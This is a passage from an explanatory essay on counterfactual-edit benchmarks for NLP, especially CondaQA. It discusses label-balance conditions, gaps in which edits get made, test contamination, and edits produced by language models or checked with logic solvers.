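Edits can remove a link between a word and an answer, or create a new one. In their 2021 paper, Gardner and colleagues worked out a condition for removing it. Suppose that 300 film reviews contain the word "amazing", and 200 of them are positive. Editors rewrite all 300 but leave "amazing" in place. The result depends on how often they reverse the verdict:

| Verdicts reversed | Positive after editing | Negative after editing |
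|---|---|---|
| None | 200 | 100 |
| Half, chosen at random | 150 | 150 |
| All | 100 | 200 |

Suppose "amazing" appears in 200 positive reviews and 100 negative ones, and that the edits keep the word. Reversing the verdict in half of each group turns 100 positive reviews negative and 50 negative ones positive. That leaves 150 of each, so "amazing" no longer favours either answer. Reversing every verdict makes the word as strong a sign of a negative review as it was of a positive one.

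Editors also add words. Let *e* be the share of edited reviews containing "amazing" in which the editor put it there, and *s* the share of them whose verdict changed. As before, *r* is the probability that whoever collected the data rejected a negative review containing the word. The result that Gardner and colleagues derive can be rearranged as

share positive = 1/2 + (1 − *e*) × (1 − 2*s*) × *r* / (2(2 − *r*)).

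In the example, *r* is 0.5 and *e* is 0, so the last fraction is 1/6 and the share runs from 2/3 when *s* is 0 down to 1/3 when *s* is 1. The share is exactly one half in only three cases. The data had no bias to begin with (*r* = 0), editors added the word to every edited review that contains it (*e* = 1), or half of the edits changed the answer (*s* = 1/2). The second case would require adding every word to texts that lacked it, which Gardner and colleagues call "somewhat nonsensical" for language. That leaves the third. (Their original proof contained an error, which Sarthak Jain pointed out, and this is the corrected version.)

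The derivation assumes that an editor's choice of which words to change is independent of whether the answer changes, and that words occur independently of one another. Gardner and colleagues say that no human edits to language will meet these assumptions. In the example, if editors still reversed 150 verdicts but all of them came from positive reviews, only 50 of the 300 would be positive, and "amazing" would be a stronger clue than before. Gardner and colleagues therefore treat one half as a guideline and advise dataset makers to keep checking the finished data for links between words and answers.

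The condition also applies to the edited items alone. If a test combines them with the originals, reversing every verdict balances it at 300 positive and 300 negative reviews, while reversing half gives 350 and 250. So the best share of verdicts to reverse depends on whether researchers score the edited items separately or together with the originals, as in CondaQA's groups.

Gardner and colleagues suggest using more workers. This helps when workers have different habits, because the habits partly cancel out, but it doesn't help with habits that everyone shares or that the instructions encourage. They also suggest using different editing procedures for training and test data, so that a habit learned from one is less useful on the other. CondaQA used the same procedure for both.

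### Changes that nobody makes

A test can only include changes that its editors think of. Joshi and He (2021), in *An Investigation of the (In)effectiveness of Counterfactually Augmented Data*, used simple rules to sort edits that Kaushik's crowdworkers made to SNLI pairs. Of about 6,900 examples, 2,760 replaced a phrase, 1,568 replaced single words, 1,462 only inserted words and 562 only deleted them. Another 344 changed a number or quantifier, and 200 (3%) changed a negation.

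In one of their examples, a premise describes a woman standing next to her two children, who are eating a pizza. The hypothesis "The two children near the lady are eating something" is true. An editor can make it false by changing "eating" to "drinking" or "two" to "three". If every editor changes the verb, the word "two" appears equally often with both answers, and a model trained on these examples can learn that the number of children is irrelevant.

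Joshi and He put this into a small mathematical model. Each example has a label of +1 or −1 and some numerical features, all of which tend to match the label in the training data. Some features are robust, meaning they still match the label in new data, and others are spurious. An editor reverses the label and adjusts some of the robust features to fit. The unchanged features now occur equally often with either label, so a linear model gives them no weight. This is correct for the spurious features but wrong for any robust feature the editor didn't change.

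Whether such editing does more harm than good depends on how much of the useful information the edited features carry. Call this share *a*, measured as the squared length of their average values when the squared length for all robust features is 1. Joshi and He state that training with the edits is worse than training without them if *a* is below about 0.767. Their definitions seem to give a lower threshold. With robust and spurious features of equal strength, the error without edits is 1/6, and the error with them is

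(1 − *a*) / (2(1 + *a*)),

which exceeds 1/6 only if *a* is below 0.5. Under either threshold, edits that cover too few of the relevant features make the trained model worse.

To test this on real edits, they trained RoBERTa on 700 SNLI pairs and 700 edited versions, all with the same type of edit. For comparison, they trained it on 1,400 ordinary SNLI pairs. The table shows each model's accuracy on each type of edit in the test data.

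| Training data | Single words | Insertions | Phrases | Quantifiers | Negation | Deletions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary pairs | 75.2 | 74.9 | 76.8 | 74.4 | 69.3 | 65.8 |
| Single-word edits | 79.7 | 68.6 | 71.5 | 69.9 | 66.0 | 61.8 |
| Insertions | 67.8 | 79.3 | 70.5 | 66.3 | 55.0 | 69.8 |
| Phrase edits | 77.1 | 76.4 | 75.3 | 71.3 | 66.8 | 70.2 |

Training on insertions raised accuracy on insertions by about 4 points but lowered it on negation by 14. None of the three sets of edits beat ordinary pairs on negation. Phrase edits did the least damage, probably because replacing a phrase covers many kinds of change. Results were better on BoolQ, where training that included 683 single-word edits improved the average score on all five types of edit tested.

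Joshi and He kept the number of SNLI training examples constant and found that adding more types of edit raised accuracy on MNLI, a similar test with texts from other sources. But adding more of the crowdworkers' edits eventually stopped helping. Beyond about 2,000 examples, ordinary SNLI pairs were better training data, which suggests that workers kept making the same kinds of change.

The edits also strengthened an existing artifact in SNLI, where hypotheses with "no", "not" or "n't" were already mostly contradictions. Joshi and He found that adding the edited pairs raised that share. They then tested models on MNLI pairs whose hypothesis contains a negation but doesn't contradict the premise. A model trained on ordinary pairs got 63.3% of these right, and one trained with the edits got 55.7%.

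Most of these findings concern training and don't make scores on edited test items wrong. A model that never trains on CondaQA can't learn from it to ignore the features that its workers left unchanged. Testing has a coverage gap instead, because a high score doesn't show how a model handles kinds of edits that nobody wrote. The negation artifact affects both training and testing. If negated hypotheses are mostly contradictions in the edited test items too, a model will get credit for relying on that pattern.

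CondaQA narrows the gap by prescribing three kinds of edit, so every complete group has a scope edit and an affirmative one. But workers chose how to change the scope, and Ravichander and colleagues don't report how common each strategy was. If most workers swapped two names, as in the sentence about Sunni and Shia scholars, a scope score would depend mainly on how well models handle swapped names.

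### What the selection leaves out

CondaQA let its workers avoid passages whose negation was hard to reverse. This probably made the edits better, but it also removed some of the passages where a misread negation is hardest to notice. In a technical passage, several later steps may depend on a negated statement, and reversing it would mean rewriting the argument. A CondaQA score is therefore weak evidence of how well a model handles negation in such passages.

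Dropping questions on which the verifiers disagreed has a similar effect, because it removes sound items that careful readers find difficult along with the bad ones. In CEBaB, by contrast, if the workers reached no majority on any label in a family of reviews, Abraham and colleagues moved the whole family to the training portion. The test set is just as selective, but the disputed texts remain available for study.

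Only about 3% of CondaQA's test questions, roughly 200, have an answer other than "yes", "no" or "don't know". The dataset therefore can't show much about whether a model would write a correct answer in its own words, and experiments by Kim and colleagues suggest that the answer format can matter a good deal.

All the passages are in English, and Ravichander and colleagues suggest extending the procedure to other languages. Translating the existing items might not be enough. In Spanish, for example, "no vi nada" has two negative words but means "I saw nothing", so counting negation cues or removing one would have different effects than in English.

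### Whether later models have seen the test

Ravichander and colleagues released the passages, questions and answers publicly, so later models may have trained on them and could then answer from memory. This has happened to other tests. *NLP Evaluation in trouble* (2023) reports that ChatGPT, GitHub Copilot and WizardCoder could each reproduce the opening lines of the training data for CoNLL03, a test of recognizing names in news text. People had uploaded that dataset several times to GitHub, a code-sharing site that all three models had trained on.

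*LatestEval* (2023) looked for subtler signs by measuring perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts a text better. If a model predicts a test's text much better than comparable new text, it was probably trained on the test's text. The paper checked three reading tests and found clear memorization of two. On the third, SQuAD 2.0, small models showed no sign of memorization, but the signs grew stronger with model size.

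The effect of contamination depends on which text was in a model's training data. *An Open Source Data Contamination Report for Large Language Models* (2023) distinguishes web pages that contain only a test question from pages that also contain the answer, which pose the greater risk. CondaQA's original passages are on Wikipedia, but its questions and edits are not. A model that has memorized only the Wikipedia article will often answer wrongly on the edited versions, whereas one that has memorized CondaQA's files could answer correctly on every version.

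No one appears to have published a check of whether any model has memorized CondaQA. The 2022 scores are fairly safe from memorization, because Ravichander and colleagues tested OpenAI's models before releasing the data. Llama 3.2 came later and could have been trained on it, but the 3B version got too many questions wrong to have memorized many of the answers. It is not known whether the larger models of 2025 and 2026 have memorized the dataset.

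The edits would make it easier to check whether a model has trained on the dataset. For example, one sentence written for CondaQA falsely describes Joe Pesci as already famous before *Raging Bull*. If a model could continue a passage with dozens of such sentences word for word, it would almost certainly have trained on the dataset or a copy of it. Failure to do so would be weaker evidence that it had not, since a model can remember an answer without being able to reproduce the passage.

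### Looser rewrites, edits by models and edits checked by a solver

Replacing small edits with full rewrites can add variety. A program can extract the words for a film review's subject matter, and a language model trained only on reviews with the opposite verdict can then write a new review around them. These rewrites can sound more natural than minimal edits and make useful training data. They are less suitable for testing because so much changes at once that, when the answer changes, it is no longer clear which words the tested model responded to.

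Language models can also make small edits, with other models checking the results. Klein used this method to study whether irrelevant features of a text affect measurements of a model's internal state. Much like CondaQA's paraphrase edits, gpt-oss-120b added or removed negations in product reviews without changing the meaning, for example by changing "doesn't work" to "fails". Klein kept only the edits that two models both accepted, which were 58% of the 1,427 negation edits, compared with 93% of the edits that changed the gender of the person in a short biography.

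Measured against CEBaB's human labels, the judges rejected 84% of the failed edits but also half of the good ones. Screening raised the share of correct edits in Klein's sample of 529 from 83% to 94%. The gain would be much smaller for the whole of CEBaB. If 10 of 1,000 edits had failed, the same judges would remove about 8 of them and 495 of the 990 good edits. Screening makes sense when editing is cheap and failures are common, but it would waste about half of the money spent on careful crowdworkers.

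The half that remains may also be unrepresentative. One judge, from the Qwen family, often flagged changes that CEBaB's workers had not noticed, so subtle edits may be more likely to be removed. The other judge was gpt-oss-120b, which had also written the edits to the product reviews. Its labels matched the human majority on 92% of the CEBaB pairs, about as often as a single worker's did, but it often missed changes in the strength of an opinion. When Klein planted such changes in accepted edits, it still accepted 58% to 68% of them. Requiring both judges to accept an edit reduced this to at most 18%.

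Negation seems to be especially hard for this method. Klein had two more models, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1, read 50 of the accepted negation edits. They rated 12% and 22% of the edits wrong, mostly where the editor had added a negation. For example, changing "one-of-a-kind" to "not ordinary" weakens the praise. The sample is small and no person checked it, but an error rate above 10% after screening would be a serious problem for a test about negation.

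A third approach gets the new gold answer from a logic program. In *Beyond Surface Forms*, Thatikonda, Buntine and Shareghi (2026) translated reasoning problems into formal logic and changed one operator at a time, such as replacing "or" with "and", deleting a "not" or turning "less than" into "greater than". A solver then worked out whether the answer had changed, and Gemini 2.5 Flash rewrote the original sentence to match, for example by putting the blue book to the left of the yellow one instead of to the right. Three people checked 90 of the rewritten sentences, and a majority accepted 89 of them.

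This method can compare edits that change the answer with edits of the same kind that don't. The table shows the change in a model's accuracy, in percentage points, after a single edit, and how often the model repeated the old answer when the answer should have changed. In FOLIO, the model must decide whether a conclusion follows from a set of statements, and in Logical Deduction it must work out the order of objects.

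| Model | FOLIO, same answer | FOLIO, new answer | Deduction, same answer | Deduction, new answer | Old answer repeated, FOLIO | Old answer repeated, Deduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B | +3.6 | −23.3 | +2.8 | −13.0 | 27.5% | 13.1% |
| Gemma 3 12B | +5.9 | −16.0 | +3.4 | −7.7 | 29.0% | 17.1% |
| Llama 3 8B | +5.3 | −21.3 | −4.1 | −8.7 | 42.0% | 16.0% |
| Qwen3 4B | −0.1 | −22.7 | −0.7 | −0.3 | 15.9% | 3.4% |

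On FOLIO, all four models lost at least 16 points when the answer changed but hardly any when it stayed the same. Thatikonda and colleagues suggest that the models may have relied on answers memorized from the published test. That is possible, but a model that overlooked the changed operator would also repeat the old answer, even if it had never seen the problem before. Qwen3 4B rarely repeated the old answer but still lost 22.7 points, so its errors seem to come more from difficulty with the new problem. The edited problems may be harder, since Thatikonda and colleagues note that a new answer often requires substantially different reasoning. The FOLIO figures come from only about 50 problems, and the models are small by current standards.

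Accuracy hid some of the instability even when an edit left the correct answer unchanged. After one such edit, Gemma 3 27B switched from a right answer to a wrong one, or the reverse, on 16% of the edited FOLIO problems. Its accuracy changed little, from 81.2% to 82.1%, because the two kinds of switch nearly cancelled out.

The solver also exposed errors in the original tests, and Thatikonda and colleagues corrected the gold answers to six of 224 logic puzzles from a law school admission test. If the translation into logic is right, the solver is more reliable than any crowdworker or model judge. The only sentence rejected in the human check came from a faulty translation.

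The method covers a much narrower range of questions because it needs problems in which every relevant fact is stated and has a formal equivalent. A solver could confirm that Disraeli accepted his middle-class birth in one version of a passage and not in another, but it could not work out whether a biography about that birth would have flattered him unless someone first wrote rules for what flatters people.
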